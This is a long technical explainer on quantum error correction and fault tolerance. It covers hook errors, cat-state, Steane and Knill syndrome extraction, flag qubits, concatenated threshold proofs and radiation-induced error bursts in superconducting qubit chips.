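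Designers can also easily misjudge whether a gate order is safe. *Junction Hook Errors in the Color Code* (2026) examined a gate order for the color code, a relative of the surface code, whose designers had stated that it preserved the full distance. An exact calculation gave an effective distance of six for the distance-seven code and eight for the distance-nine code. In each case, a hook error at a junction in the error chain reduced the number of faults needed to cause a logical error by one.

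Ye and colleagues count about 3 × 10²⁴ possible gate orders for the distance-five surface code alone, too many to try them all, so several groups use automated searches. Zhang's team searched for circuits for a family of codes whose checks each cover six qubits, so that one ancilla fault can leave three data errors. They found a circuit with eight layers of gates whose logical error rate was 52 to 81 percent lower than that of IBM's seven-layer reference circuit. The better gate order more than offset the errors added by the longer running time.

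For some small codes, a good gate order is enough to protect the data from a single ancilla fault. Gupta and colleagues looked for codes in which every harmful hook error has a distinct syndrome, so the decoder can identify and correct it. They found suitable checks and gate orders for 3,177 of 3,379 seven-qubit codes and for all 335,415 eight-qubit codes they examined. All of these codes have distance three, so the result doesn't cover several faults at once.

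### What a correction gadget must guarantee

A set of check results can mislead the machine even if every measurement works and no error spreads, whether as a hook error or otherwise.

The qubits of the seven-qubit code from the previous section can be numbered so that the three checks for bit flips cover qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7; qubits 2, 3, 6 and 7; and qubits 1, 3, 5 and 7. If a failed check counts as 1 and a passed check as 0, the three results in this order give the position of a single bit flip in binary. For example, a flip on qubit 5 gives 101. If a flip hits qubit 7 just after the machine has measured the first check, only the other two checks fail, so the syndrome is 011, which points to qubit 3. The machine then flips qubit 3, and the single fault has led to errors on both qubits 3 and 7. The next round of checks gives 100, so the machine flips qubit 4, which completes a logical error.

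A fault-tolerant correction gadget has to rule this out. Suppose that the incoming block has r errors, that s faults occur inside the gadget, and that the code corrects t errors. Tansuwannont, Pato and Brown (2022), in *Adaptive syndrome measurements for Shor-style error correction*, state two conditions:

- **Correctness.** If r + s ≤ t, perfectly decoding the outgoing block gives the same encoded state as perfectly decoding the incoming one.
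- **Recovery.** If s ≤ t, the outgoing block differs from some codeword by at most s errors, however many errors it had when it came in.

The circuit in the example violates the recovery condition because one fault leaves two errors. The condition for gates lets incoming errors pass through as long as they don't multiply within a block, whereas the recovery condition allows only errors caused by faults in the correction itself to remain afterward.

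This is the strong version. The weak version requires recovery only when r + s ≤ t. Suppose a block of a distance-three code arrives with two errors and no fault occurs during correction. The strong version still requires the block to leave as an exact codeword, though possibly the wrong one, while the weak version places no requirement on the output.

Concatenated codes depend on the guarantee that a block ends up at a codeword, even if it is the wrong one. In these codes, each qubit of an outer code is itself a block of an inner code. If an inner block returns to a wrong codeword, the outer code has one wrong qubit, which it can correct. If the inner block stays somewhere between codewords, the outer code has no well-defined qubit to correct. Surface codes gain protection by growing the grid, without an outer code, so the weak version of the guarantee is enough for them.

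### Shor's checked cat states

Shor's method replaces the single ancilla with one ancilla for each qubit in the check. For X₁X₂X₃X₄, the machine prepares four ancillas in the state |0000⟩ + |1111⟩, called a cat state. Each ancilla then controls a CNOT onto its own data qubit. The |1111⟩ part flips all four data qubits and the |0000⟩ part flips none, just as with a single ancilla. If the check fails, the state becomes |0000⟩ − |1111⟩. The machine applies a Hadamard gate to each ancilla and measures all four. The check has passed if the number of 1s is even and failed if it is odd.

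Because each ancilla touches only one data qubit, an error on one ancilla can cause at most one error in the block. But preparing the cat state requires gates between the ancillas, and a fault there can spread before the ancillas interact with the data. Suppose the machine starts with one qubit in |0⟩ + |1⟩ and uses CNOTs to copy its value from each qubit to the next. After two CNOTs, the first three qubits are in the state |000⟩ + |111⟩. If a bit flip hits the third qubit, they are in |001⟩ + |110⟩. The last CNOT works correctly and copies the flipped value to the fourth qubit, which gives |0011⟩ + |1100⟩.

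Gottesman uses this state, which differs from the proper cat state by two bit flips, to show why the obvious preparation circuit is unsafe. If the machine used it, one part of the state would flip data qubits 3 and 4 and the other would flip 1 and 2. This is the same hook error as before, so spreading the check over four ancillas would not have prevented it.

The machine therefore has to test the cat state before it interacts with the data, as with magic states. It compares two of the four qubits by applying a CNOT from each onto an extra ancilla, as in the quantum repetition code, and discards the cat state if they differ. In the example, comparing the first qubit with the fourth reveals the fault.

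The test can also fail, but it can't create the same problem. The extra ancilla is the target of both CNOTs, so only phase flips can spread from it to the cat state. A phase flip on a cat qubit makes the check result wrong but doesn't reach the data, and two phase flips are no worse than one.

The machine has to repeat its measurements to catch wrong results, and repetition also handles errors that arrive partway through a round. In the original scheme, the machine measures the full syndrome until it gets the same answer t + 1 times in a row. If at most t faults occur, at least one of those rounds was free of faults, so the repeated syndrome was correct at the end of that round. Each fault can interrupt a run of identical answers and waste up to t + 1 rounds, so the worst case is (t + 1)² rounds, or 25 for a distance-nine code.

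Tansuwannont and colleagues reduced this number by using the whole history of syndromes. A change from one round to the next shows that a fault has occurred, which limits how many more can occur, so the machine can often stop measuring earlier. Their strong version needs at most (t + 3)²/4 − 1 rounds, or 11 for distance nine. The weak version needs at most (t + 3)²/4 − 2, so the stronger guarantee adds at most about one round. In simulations of color codes with distances d from three to nine, both versions needed no more than d rounds on average.

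Even so, each check needs one ancilla for every data qubit it involves, plus those used for testing, and each repetition needs new cat states. Gottesman describes the method as laborious and rarely used. However, it works for any stabilizer code, and all the gates on the data for one check can run at the same time because the machine prepares and tests the cat states beforehand.

### Steane's encoded ancilla blocks

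Steane's method measures many checks at once by using a whole encoded block as the ancilla. It applies to CSS codes, where a transversal CNOT between two blocks performs a logical CNOT.

To find bit flips, the machine prepares an ancilla block in the logical state |0⟩ + |1⟩ and applies a transversal CNOT from the data block to it. Every bit flip in the data spreads to the same position in the ancilla block. The machine then measures all the ancilla qubits, and an ordinary computer works out from the resulting word where the errors are. Flipping the logical state |0⟩ + |1⟩ leaves it unchanged, so the CNOT has no logical effect and the measured word contains no information about the stored value. To find phase flips, the machine uses a different ancilla block, in logical |0⟩, as the control of the transversal CNOT, so the data's phase flips spread to it.

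One faulty measurement changes one bit of the word, which looks exactly like a data error at that position. The machine may then flip a healthy qubit, but this leaves one error for one fault, which the recovery condition permits. A data error that arrives during the procedure also can't produce the half-finished syndrome that caused a wrong correction in the seven-qubit code above, because the error either reaches the ancilla block at its position or doesn't. The machine therefore doesn't need to repeat the measurement, as *Continuous-angle logical rotations in the Steane code* (2026) points out.

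Errors also spread from the ancilla block to the data block. The transversal CNOT turns one error in the ancilla block into at most one error in the data block, but a single fault during the ancilla block's encoding can leave several errors in it, and the CNOT would then spread them all to the data block.

So these blocks need testing as well. One way is to prepare several blocks separately and compare them using Steane's procedure, discarding them if any check fails. A group of errors from one preparation fault can then pass only if a separate fault gives another block errors that cancel it in the syndrome. This testing accounts for much of the overhead, because each round of correction uses up two encoded blocks, and each may require further blocks to test it.

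### Knill's teleportation method

Knill's method moves the encoded state to a fresh block and measures the old one. The machine prepares two blocks in the joint logical state |00⟩ + |11⟩. If the data block is in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the three blocks together are in the state

α|000⟩ + α|011⟩ + β|100⟩ + β|111⟩,

where the data block comes first. The machine compares the data block with the first block of the pair. If they agree, α|000⟩ + β|111⟩ remains, and if they disagree, α|011⟩ + β|100⟩ remains. A measurement of the relative phase then removes the first two blocks from the superposition. The last block is left in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, except for a possible logical bit flip or phase flip that the results identify and the machine can undo. This is quantum teleportation, performed on encoded blocks.

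The machine makes the comparison by applying a transversal CNOT and then measuring every qubit of the two blocks. This gives many more results than teleportation needs, and the extra ones form the syndrome. Errors on the old data qubits can affect how the machine interprets the results, but they can't spread to the new block. If there are too many errors, the machine may apply the wrong logical correction, which leaves the new block near a wrong codeword. The strong recovery condition allows this outcome.

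Unlike Steane's method, Knill's works for any stabilizer code. It requires a tested pair of encoded blocks for every round, and a fault in preparing the output block can pass several errors into the data. Both methods put most of the work into preparing the ancillas. Gottesman notes that the data therefore spends little time waiting and has fewer chances to pick up new errors.

### Flag qubits

Flag qubits let the machine keep the simple circuit with one ancilla per check. They signal to the decoder that a hook error may have occurred, but they don't stop the error from reaching the data.

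The flag is an extra qubit that starts as |0⟩. The ancilla controls one CNOT onto the flag after the first data gate and another before the last data gate. Without faults, the two CNOTs cancel and the flag reads 0. If a bit flip hits the ancilla between them, only one of them flips the flag, so it reads 1. A phase flip on the flag can spread to the ancilla and make the check result wrong, but it can't reach the data.

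The seven-qubit code shows why this single bit is valuable. Suppose the machine measures the check X₄X₅X₆X₇ in that order and a bit flip hits the ancilla halfway. The data is left with flips on qubits 6 and 7. They cancel in two of the three checks for bit flips and fail only the one on qubits 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the syndrome is 001. An ordinary decoder flips qubit 1, which causes a logical error. Changing the gate order wouldn't help, because in this code any two bit flips have the same syndrome as a single flip somewhere else. But if the flag reads 1, the error probably came from the ancilla. The possible errors on the data are then a flip on qubit 4, flips on qubits 6 and 7, or a flip on qubit 7. Their syndromes are 100, 001 and 111, which are all different, so the decoder can interpret 001 as flips on qubits 6 and 7.

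Flags save a lot of hardware in small codes. *Universal Fault Tolerance with Non-Transversal Clifford Gates* (2025) compared circuits for the five-qubit code, the smallest that corrects any single-qubit error. A straightforward circuit with cat states used 112 qubits and 144 CNOTs if the machine could not reset and reuse its ancillas. A circuit with flags used 28 qubits and 90 CNOTs. Tansuwannont and colleagues state that a general code of distance d requires d + 1 ancillas. The machine still has to repeat the syndrome measurement, because flags don't catch every false reading. The gates also have to run one after another, since they share one ancilla.

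Flags can also slow decoding. Kishony and Fowler used flags in a surface-code operation where some checks stretch over two squares. Without flags, hook errors cut the circuit's distance roughly in half, from 2k + 1 to k + 1. Flags restored the full distance, but matching decoders couldn't properly use the flag results. A search-based decoder could, but it ran a thousand to ten thousand times slower.

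*Fault-Tolerant Cut-Cat State Syndrome Extraction for Quantum Codes* (Forlivesi, Valentini and Chiani, 2026) combines ideas from both approaches. Its method uses a cat state with half as many qubits as the check, so each cat qubit interacts with two data qubits and can cause a small hook error. The machine then compares neighboring cat qubits to locate these errors. With fast resets, the method needs less than half as many qubits at one time as full cat states do, and the data interactions still run largely in parallel.

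Flags can also protect the preparation of the encoded blocks that Steane's and Knill's methods use up. *Flag at origin* (Forlivesi and Amaro, 2025) arranges the preparation circuit so that every qubit is either always a control or always a target. Bit flips can then spread only from the controls and phase flips only from the targets, so a flag on each qubit can catch the relevant error where it starts. If any flag reads 1, the machine restarts the preparation.

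Larger codes need more restarts. In simulations with a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, 98 percent of attempts passed for the seven-qubit code, whose circuit needed 15 CNOTs. For a 71-qubit color code with distance 11, the circuit needed 829 CNOTs and about 21 percent passed. Forlivesi and Amaro also prepared a logical |0⟩ in a 23-qubit code on a trapped-ion machine, where 47 percent of attempts passed. Of the 6,140 accepted states, 2 were wrong, an error rate of about 0.03 percent, compared with 0.06 percent for a single physical qubit. With so few failures, the true rate could be from 0.009 to 0.12 percent, so the test is too small to show which has the lower error rate.

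### Fault-tolerant circuits on real hardware

Fault-tolerant circuits contain more gates than ordinary ones, so whether they help on a real machine has to be tested by experiment. Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski (2026), in *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer*, tested this on Quantinuum's Helios-1 with a small circuit that adds binary numbers, passing the carry from each digit to the next. They ran one-bit addition both on bare qubits and in fault-tolerant form. The bare version failed with probability (3.5 ± 1.3) × 10⁻³ and the fault-tolerant version with probability (6.0 ± 5.9) × 10⁻⁵, lower by a factor of nearly 60.

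The uncertainty is large because the fault-tolerant version failed only once. The codes had distance two, so they could detect a single error but not locate it, and runs with a detected error had to be discarded. The experiment also used a check built into the addition itself and a filter that removed results affected by bursts of errors. The check raised the number of faults needed for an undetected failure from two to four in many parts of the circuit. The improvement therefore came from the codes, the check and the filter together, and it demonstrates error detection rather than error correction.

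An older trapped-ion experiment, *Demonstration of fault-tolerant universal quantum gate operations* (2021), isolated the effect of a flag more cleanly by preparing the same encoded state with and without a final test that used one flag qubit. The test increased the number of two-qubit gates from 8 to 11, but the infidelity, a measure of how far the result is from the intended state, fell from 9.0 to 1.2 percent. Here too, the machine kept only the states that passed.

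Correcting data that the machine can't discard is more demanding. In *Modular fault-tolerant quantum computing on a non-CSS code*, Freund, Butt and colleagues (2026) used flags to correct errors in the five-qubit code on a 16-ion machine, choosing each correction based on the measured syndrome. When they prepared a logical qubit and measured it immediately, the average infidelity was 5.2 percent. With one round of error correction in between, it rose to 26.8 percent, mainly because of errors in the two-qubit gates. The circuit was designed so that no single fault could cause an error the code couldn't correct, but several faults often occurred in the same round on this machine, and the correction added more errors than it removed.

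## How containment makes larger codes more reliable

The conditions on gates and correction circuits each apply to a single gadget. A long computation chains millions of gadgets, and an error that one gadget leaves in a block is still there when the next gadget starts. A proof that the whole chain works has to show that a second error rarely occurs in the same block while the first is still present.

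*Quantum Accuracy Threshold for Concatenated Distance-3 Codes* (Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, 2005) gave such a proof for distance-three codes, which correct only one error. Aharonov and Ben-Or, and separately Kitaev, already had proofs for codes that correct at least two. Those codes can correct both an error that arrives with the data and another that a fault adds during the operation. A distance-three code can't correct both, so a gadget with a single fault may fail if the incoming data carries a leftover error. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek had stated a criterion for distance-three codes but had not proved it.

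### Why one fault is harmless

The proof treats each gate and the correction steps around it as one group, which Aliferis and colleagues call an extended gadget or extended rectangle. For a CNOT between two blocks, the group has five gadgets: a leading correction on each incoming block, the gate itself, and a trailing correction on each outgoing block. For a code that corrects one error, the earlier conditions mean that a correction without faults always produces an exact codeword, and the right one if the block had at most one error. They also mean that a single error or fault causes at most one error in each outgoing block.

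Suppose exactly one fault occurs in the CNOT's group. If the fault is in the gate, both leading corrections work, so both blocks enter the gate as exact codewords. The gate leaves at most one error in each block, and the trailing corrections remove them. If the fault is in a trailing correction, both blocks enter and leave the gate without errors, and the faulty correction leaves at most one error in its own block. If the fault is in a leading correction, its block may enter the gate with one error, which the gate may copy to the other block. Because the other block enters without errors, each block leaves the gate with at most one, and the trailing corrections remove them.

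In every case, a perfect decoder would recover the output of a perfect CNOT. The argument doesn't depend on what the faulty component did, so it covers even the worst possible fault.

It also keeps failures from compounding. If an earlier group failed, it may have left a block in the wrong codeword. The next leading correction can't detect this, but it still delivers a codeword, so the next gate operates correctly on the wrong data. The computation has failed, but only one group caused the failure.

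### Why the groups overlap

The correction between two consecutive gates belongs to both of their groups, as the trailing correction of one and the leading correction of the other. The groups overlap because if the circuit were simply cut into separate pieces, each consisting of a gate and the correction after it, one fault in each of two consecutive pieces could cause a logical error. Suppose a fault in the correction after the first gate leaves an error on qubit 3 of a block, and a fault in the second gate then damages qubit 5 of the same block. The next correction will turn these two errors into a logical error.

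Overlapping groups account for this because the second gate's group contains both faults. *A Comparative Code Study for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (Cross, DiVincenzo and Terhal, 2009) gives the same reason for including the leading correction: a fault there may be harmless until it combines with a later one.

Because consecutive groups overlap, their failures are not independent. If one fault is in the shared correction, three faults are enough to put two in each group, whereas two separate groups would need four. Aliferis and colleagues deal with this by assigning the shared correction to the later group. The earlier group then has only one fault left, so its gate works, and the three faults count as a single failure.

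### From p to p²

A location is one use of a component: a gate, a preparation, a measurement, or one time step in which a qubit waits. Suppose a fault occurs at each location independently with probability p. (The next section covers faults with a common cause.) Because a single fault is harmless, an extended gadget can fail only if it contains at least two.

Both locations in any particular pair fail with probability p². If A pairs are harmful, the probability that at least one of them occurs is at most Ap². Three or more faults can also do harm without including a harmful pair, but at low error rates this adds very little to the total.

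An unprotected gate fails with probability p, so encoding helps if Ap² is less than p, or equivalently if p is below the threshold 1/A. With A = 10,000, the threshold is 10⁻⁴, or one fault in 10,000 operations. At p = 10⁻⁵, the encoded gate fails with probability at most 10⁻⁶, which is at most a tenth as often as the unprotected gate. At p = 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻², so the encoded gate may fail more often than the unprotected one.

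### Nesting the code

A tenfold improvement isn't enough for a long computation, so concatenated codes repeat the encoding, nesting blocks within blocks. The circuits are nested in the same way, with a complete gadget and its corrections replacing each component. Spencer and colleagues calculate that two levels of the seven-qubit code use 49 qubits and have distance nine. A third level raises these to 343 qubits and distance 27.

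A level-two group can fail only if two of the level-one groups inside it fail, and each of those failures takes two faults. The proof makes this precise by placing a hypothetical perfect decoder after the level-one gadgets and moving it backward through the circuit. As the decoder passes each group, it replaces the group with a perfect gate if the group worked or a faulty gate if it failed. This turns the level-two circuit into an ordinary level-one circuit with a few faulty components, to which the original argument applies.

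These faulty gates differ from physical ones in that their effects on the data can depend on errors left over in the blocks. The effects can therefore be correlated even when the physical faults are independent. The proof still holds because it relies only on where faults occur.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the failure probabilities at successive levels, then each is at most A times the square of the one before. Multiplying both sides by A gives Apₖ₊₁ ≤ (Apₖ)², so each level squares the product of A and the failure probability. After k levels,

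pₖ ≤ (1/A)(Ap)^(2^k).

With A = 10,000 and p = 10⁻⁵, the product Ap is 0.1. Each level squares it, giving 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ after one, two and three levels. Dividing by A gives upper bounds of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² on the failure probability per gate. With three levels, a computation of a billion gates would fail with probability at most 1 in 1,000. A fourth level would lower the bound per gate to 10⁻²⁰.

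The circuits become very large. In the design that Aliferis and colleagues analyzed, a CNOT with its trailing corrections has 291 locations, so a CNOT encoded at three levels can have about 25 million. But each level multiplies the circuit's size by a fixed factor while doubling the exponent in the error bound, so the overhead grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

### When a single fault can ruin a block

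All of this depends on no single fault being able to cause a failure, wherever it occurs. Hook errors can easily violate this condition. With one ancilla per check and no flags, each of the seven-qubit code's six checks contains a location where one fault is enough to cause a failure.

Suppose each extended gadget has 20 locations where a fault ruins a block. The probability that at least one of them fails is about 20p. At p = 10⁻⁵ this is 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the encoded gate is 20 times worse than the bare gate. Nesting then multiplies the failure probability by about 20 again at each level:

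| Levels of encoding | Qubits per block | Failure bound if every single fault is harmless | Approximate failure probability with 20 harmful locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹² | 0.08 |

The last column counts only single faults. Including harmful pairs of faults would raise the failure rates at the higher levels even further. Both designs use the same code and the same number of data qubits, but with 343 qubits per block, the design with containment fails at most once in a trillion gates, while the one without it fails about once in 12.

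Better components don't make the second design's encoded gate more reliable than a bare gate. At p = 10⁻⁹, the encoded gate fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁸, 20 times the bare gate's rate. The design has no threshold, because 20p is greater than p however small p is. A design with even one harmful location would also have no threshold, since its encoded gate would fail at least as often as a bare one.

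A circuit can perform well even if it doesn't contain every pair of faults. The 23-qubit Golay code corrects three errors, so a strict design would survive any three faults. Cross and colleagues deliberately tested some less strict designs. In circuits that tested each encoded ancilla only once, certain pairs of faults could leave many undetected errors in an ancilla. Yet one of these circuits tolerated more noise than any other in the study, because such pairs are rare and stricter testing rejects more ancillas, which can leave the machine without one when it needs it. At a lower physical error rate of 10⁻⁴, a second round of tests did reduce the logical error rate. None of the designs allowed a single fault to cause a failure.

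A single fault can still matter in the last step of the computation. If the machine uses noisy gates to decode its final answer to a single bit, a fault in that step can make the answer wrong. The error of the whole computation then can't be made much smaller than p, as in von Neumann's rule about the final component. Aliferis and colleagues therefore assume that ordinary computing is reliable or that the answer remains encoded. The fault doesn't undermine the rest of the computation, because decoding happens only at the end.

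### Proven, simulated and measured thresholds

To estimate the threshold, Aliferis and colleagues counted harmful pairs for the seven-qubit code with Steane's correction method. The largest group, for the CNOT, has 575 locations, with 142 in each of the four correction gadgets and seven in the gate. These form 165,025 pairs. If all of them were harmful, the threshold would be about 6.06 × 10⁻⁶.

A computer search found that only 35,235 pairs of faults can cause the group to fail. Two faults in the same leading correction, for example, count against the preceding group. After small adjustments for triple faults and rejected ancillas, the count gave a threshold of at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, or about one fault in 37,000 operations. This was the best proven bound at the time.

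A circuit's reliability depends less on its size than on how many pairs of faults in it are harmful. The circuit that prepares the magic state for a T gate has 521 locations, nearly as many as the CNOT group, but only 2,330 harmful pairs. The machine tests the state repeatedly and discards it if anything looks wrong, so most pairs of faults never reach the data.

Hardware restrictions can instead lower the proven threshold. *Latency in local, two-dimensional, fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2008) applied the same method to a two-dimensional layout with local gates, which needs extra operations to swap qubits. The CNOT group grew to 791 locations and 75,880 harmful pairs, and the proven threshold fell to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

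These bounds are cautious because they assume the worst case for every fault. For random faults in the same seven-qubit circuits, Aliferis and colleagues estimated that one level of encoding helps when the physical error rate is below about 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. Cross and colleagues simulated random faults in a range of codes to find each code's pseudo-threshold, the physical error rate at which a gate with one level of encoding fails as often as an unencoded gate. The Golay code had the highest, at 2.25 × 10⁻³. That is about 80 times the bound proved in 2005, but it is for a different code and is a weaker guarantee, because it covers only one level of encoding.

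Their results also show that a larger code isn't always better. With Steane's method, the pseudo-threshold of the Bacon–Shor codes peaked at 49 qubits and then declined, because larger blocks need larger circuits to prepare and test the ancillas, and those circuits have more places where faults can occur. The pseudo-threshold of the surface codes also peaked with this method. When the simulated machine instead measured each small check with its own ancilla, the surface code's pseudo-threshold kept rising with size and seemed to approach a constant.

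Surface codes, which use a larger grid instead of nesting, are now the usual benchmark. Spencer and colleagues put the surface-code threshold at roughly 0.1 to 1 percent, a range that includes the 0.718 percent from the 2025 simulations of transversal circuits described earlier.

Proofs still lag well behind simulations. Spencer and colleagues put the physical error rates of current devices at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, about four to 40 times the bound of 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, so the proof doesn't cover those devices. Some recent work proves that a threshold exists without calculating its value. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) does this for a machine that corrects itself by applying one fixed local rule everywhere, with no measurements or outside control.

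Experiments usually test whether a larger code has fewer logical errors than a smaller one on the same machine, which would show that the machine is below the threshold. They don't usually measure the threshold directly. Google Quantum AI reported such a result for the surface code in *Nature* in 2025, and Spencer and colleagues call the demonstrations so far early ones. Results depend heavily on the circuit and the hardware, as in the trapped-ion experiments in the previous section.

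### Parallel gates and fresh qubits

The threshold also requires the machine to work on many blocks at once. If a machine with 1,000 blocks could correct only one at a time, each block would wait while the other 999 were corrected, and every time step of waiting is another location where a fault can occur. If waiting made each group 100 times larger, there would be about 10,000 times as many pairs. Because the wait grows with the number of blocks, A would increase with the size of the machine, and the threshold 1/A would shrink toward zero.

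The other requirement is a steady supply of fresh qubits. Correction moves information about errors from the data to the ancillas, which leaves the ancillas in unpredictable states. The machine has to reset them before reusing them, or old errors would corrupt the next syndrome. Preparing a large stock of ancillas at the start wouldn't work, because they would pick up errors while they waited. Noise constantly adds entropy (disorder) to the machine, and the machine has to remove it. Even the self-correcting system of Dünnweber and colleagues includes a reset among its basic operations.

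### How much spread a code can tolerate

So far, one fault could cause at most one error in a block. Dünnweber and colleagues generalize this by defining the spread, s, as the largest number of errors that a single fault can cause in any one block. If the code corrects t errors, each gadget can tolerate t/s faults, rounded down.

With a spread of two, one fault can cause two errors, so a distance-three code, which corrects only one error (t = 1), tolerates no faults. This is the broken design in the table. A distance-five code corrects two errors, so it tolerates one fault. The distance-five surface code with the N-shaped gate order is an example. A distance-nine code corrects four errors, so it tolerates two faults.

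A greater distance can therefore restore the p² behavior without eliminating the spread. The larger code needs larger gadgets, which have more harmful pairs. If A rose from 10,000 to 40,000, for example, the failure bound at p = 10⁻⁵ would be 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is four times the bound for the original design without spread, but it is lower than the failure rate of a bare gate and 50 times lower than the figure for the design with 20 harmful locations.

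If a code tolerates m faults per group, failure requires at least m + 1 faults. The probability of failure is at most Ap^(m+1), where A now counts sets of m + 1 locations, and the threshold becomes A^(−1/m). With a larger m, the failure probability falls faster as p drops below the threshold, but the threshold may rise or fall, depending on how quickly the circuits grow with m.

Dünnweber and colleagues need this flexibility because each operation in their system acts on a square of four neighboring particles, so one fault can damage all four. Operations at the edge of a block can also belong to the groups of several blocks, so one fault may count toward several failures. If an operation can belong to R groups, the exponent drops from m + 1 to (m + 1)/R, and nesting only helps if m is at least R. With R = 4, each group would have to tolerate four faults, and since each fault can damage four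 particles, the code would have to correct 16 errors. Known codes can correct any chosen number of errors in a block of fixed size, so the overhead is large but constant.

The penalty for error propagation stays fixed only if the number of qubits one fault can damage doesn't grow with the block. A quantum code can correct arbitrary errors on at most about a quarter of its qubits. If one fault can damage a third of any block, it can damage more qubits than the code can correct, so the code tolerates no faults, however large it is.

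## When one event damages many components at once

The threshold calculation assumes that faults occur independently. Under this assumption, many qubits in a block can have errors only if many separate faults occur or if gates spread the errors from a few. Well-designed gadgets limit the spread, but they can't prevent a common-cause fault, a single event that damages several components directly.

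Suppose such an event ruins a whole block with probability 10⁻⁹ during each gate. In the earlier example with p = 10⁻⁵, three levels of encoding reduced the failure bound to 10⁻¹² per gate. With these events included, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁹, and a fourth level of encoding doesn't lower it.

Shared equipment is one possible cause. In *Resilience of the surface code to error bursts* (2024), Tan, Pattison and colleagues point out that a single laser or microwave source often drives gates on many qubits, so one bad pulse can affect them all. Researchers have studied another cause, radiation striking superconducting qubits, in much more detail.

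### How a particle disables a chip

Superconducting qubits are tiny metal circuits, usually of aluminum, on a chip that operates close to absolute zero. At this temperature the metal's electrons form pairs that carry current without resistance. Each qubit contains a Josephson junction, a very thin insulating layer between two superconducting films.

Cosmic rays produce muons and other particles that reach the ground, and traces of radioactive material emit gamma rays. A particle or ray that hits the chip typically deposits 100,000 to a million electronvolts, billions of times the energy difference between a qubit's 0 and 1 states (about 25 millionths of an electronvolt). The energy spreads through the chip as vibrations (phonons), which break electron pairs in the metal. The unpaired electrons, called quasiparticles, can cross a qubit's junction and absorb its energy, turning a 1 into a 0.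 The qubits remain unreliable until most of the quasiparticles have paired up again or moved away from the junctions.

McEwen, Faoro and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving catastrophic error bursts from cosmic rays in large arrays*, observed error bursts directly on 26 qubits of a Google processor. They set all the qubits to 1, waited a microsecond and measured them together, repeating this every 100 microseconds. Normally about four qubits gave the wrong result. In one burst the number jumped to about 24, then fell back with a time constant of 25 milliseconds, which is as long as about 25,000 rounds of error correction. Bursts came at random, about once every 10 seconds.

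Faster measurements showed that the errors began around one spot and spread across the chip within about a millisecond. In the largest bursts, the qubits' average lifetime in the 1 state fell from around 15 microseconds to less than one microsecond. When the team prepared the qubits in the 0 state instead, no bursts appeared, which is consistent with quasiparticles absorbing the qubits' energy.

### The error floor

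Google's researchers used repetition codes to study how such bursts limit large codes. Repetition codes correct only bit flips or only phase flips, but they reach a large distance with few qubits. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports a logical error rate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per round at distance 25, with an apparent floor at around 10⁻⁶ caused by a high-energy event.

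Chip designers can use a technique called gap engineering to make it harder for quasiparticles to cross the junction. The superconducting gap, which sets the minimum energy of a quasiparticle, is larger in thinner aluminum films. If one side of the junction is thin enough, a quasiparticle on the thick side can't cross to the thin side even if it absorbs the qubit's energy.

In *Resisting high-energy impact events through gap engineering in superconducting qubit arrays*, McEwen, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested gap engineering on a chip with strongly and weakly gap-engineered qubits in a checkerboard pattern. They recorded 154 impacts in 100 minutes. All six weakly engineered qubits failed together about 100 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, while the strongly engineered ones showed no additional errors during any impact. The team concluded that high-energy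 impacts were no longer an obstacle to fault-tolerant computing with superconducting qubits.

In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google Quantum AI reports running a distance-29 repetition code on a gap-engineered chip for 2 × 10¹⁰ rounds. Between distances 5 and 11, each increase of two in the distance cut the logical error rate by a factor of 8.4. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the rate leveled off near 10⁻¹⁰. That is 10,000 times lower than the earlier error floor, but still too high for the largest planned computations.

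Six large bursts caused the failures at the greatest distances. Each affected about 30 neighboring qubits and faded with a time constant of about 400 microseconds. Six bursts in 2 × 10¹⁰ rounds is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per round, which is consistent with a floor near 10⁻¹⁰ if a third of the bursts ruined the stored data. The bursts came about once an hour, and a long computation could take several hours.

### The bursts that gap engineering left

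Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, looked for the cause by monitoring 60 qubits for phase errors as well as decay. They found an error burst about every 71 seconds. Quasiparticles near a junction lower the qubit's frequency even when they can't cross the junction. These frequency shifts reached 3 megahertz and lasted about a millisecond. A shift of 1 megahertz rotates the qubit's phase by a full turn in a microsecond, which is about the length of one correction round.

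Each burst also began with about 10 microseconds of ordinary decay, because newly created quasiparticles have enough energy to get over the barrier. The 2024 test measured decay only once every 100 microseconds, so it would usually have missed this initial decay. Most bursts were small, but about every 22 minutes one affected more than half the qubits.

Phase drift of this kind is partly reversible. An echo pulse flips the qubit halfway through a waiting period, so the drift in the second half cancels the drift in the first. When the team deliberately shifted the qubits' frequencies by 1 megahertz, checks signaled errors 17 percent more often in the original repetition-code circuit, but only 2 percent more often with better-placed echo pulses. With these pulses, radiation bursts disturbed the code for only about 10 microseconds. The team cautions that the method may not work directly for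 other codes.

Stronger impacts may explain the hourly bursts. In *Characterization of Radiation-Induced Errors in Superconducting Qubits Protected with Various Gap-Engineering Strategies*, Pinckney, McJunkin and colleagues (2026) placed a source of alpha particles next to gap-engineered chips. These particles carry 5.5 million electronvolts, more than muons and gamma rays usually deposit. The qubits again decayed together and recovered in about 100 microseconds. Protons and neutrons from cosmic rays can deposit similar energies, and their expected rate is consistent with one burst an hour. This explanation is compatible with Kurilovich's, since a strong impact can cause both decay and phase errors.

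Vibrations of the refrigerator can also cause bursts, which need a different remedy from those caused by radiation. *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits* (Binney, Pinckney and colleagues, 2026) describes how to tell the two kinds apart.

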